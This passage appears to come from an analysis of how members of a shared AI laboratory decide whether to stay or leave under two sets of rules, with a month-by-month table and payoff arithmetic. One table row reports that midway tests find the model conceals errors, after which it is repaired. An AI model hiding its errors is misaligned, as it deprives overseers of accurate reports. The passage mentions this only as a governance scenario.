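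| 7 | A free model overtakes the joint one | E helps to design the halfway tests |
| 8 | E proposes a year of safety research, and A refuses | The run reaches the halfway point and stops |
| 9 | A pays its contribution late | The tests find that the model conceals errors. E withdraws its notice |
| 10 | C threatens to pay late as well | Engineers work on a repair |
| 11 | The director resigns | The repaired model passes the tests, and the run resumes |
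| 12 | The members cannot agree on a new director | The members begin talks about the next run |
| 13 | A decides to wait one more month | The run ends, and the testers examine the model |
| 14 | A gives notice, and B follows because the laboratory is losing its main contributor | The laboratory releases the model to its members |
| 15 | A and B leave with the weights and train separately. Neither knows how far the other has got | A proposes a larger run |

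In the weak version, A has the same values as the member in the starting example, so it gives up at month 14. Under the better rules, no member gets everything it wants. A gets a run a fifth of the size it wanted, and E has to accept a run it opposed. E might well have left if the tests had found nothing.

The outcome would also have been less certain if the board had banned larger runs for a year. Suppose A loses only 1 a month because the rest of the laboratory is still working. It would lose 12 by waiting and gain 60 from an approval, so it should wait if it thinks the chance of approval at the end is at least 20%. With the whole laboratory idle and c at 2, the chance would have to be at least 40%. If A's own company had moved so far ahead of the laboratory that leaving was better than even a settlement, A would have no reason to stay under either set of rules.
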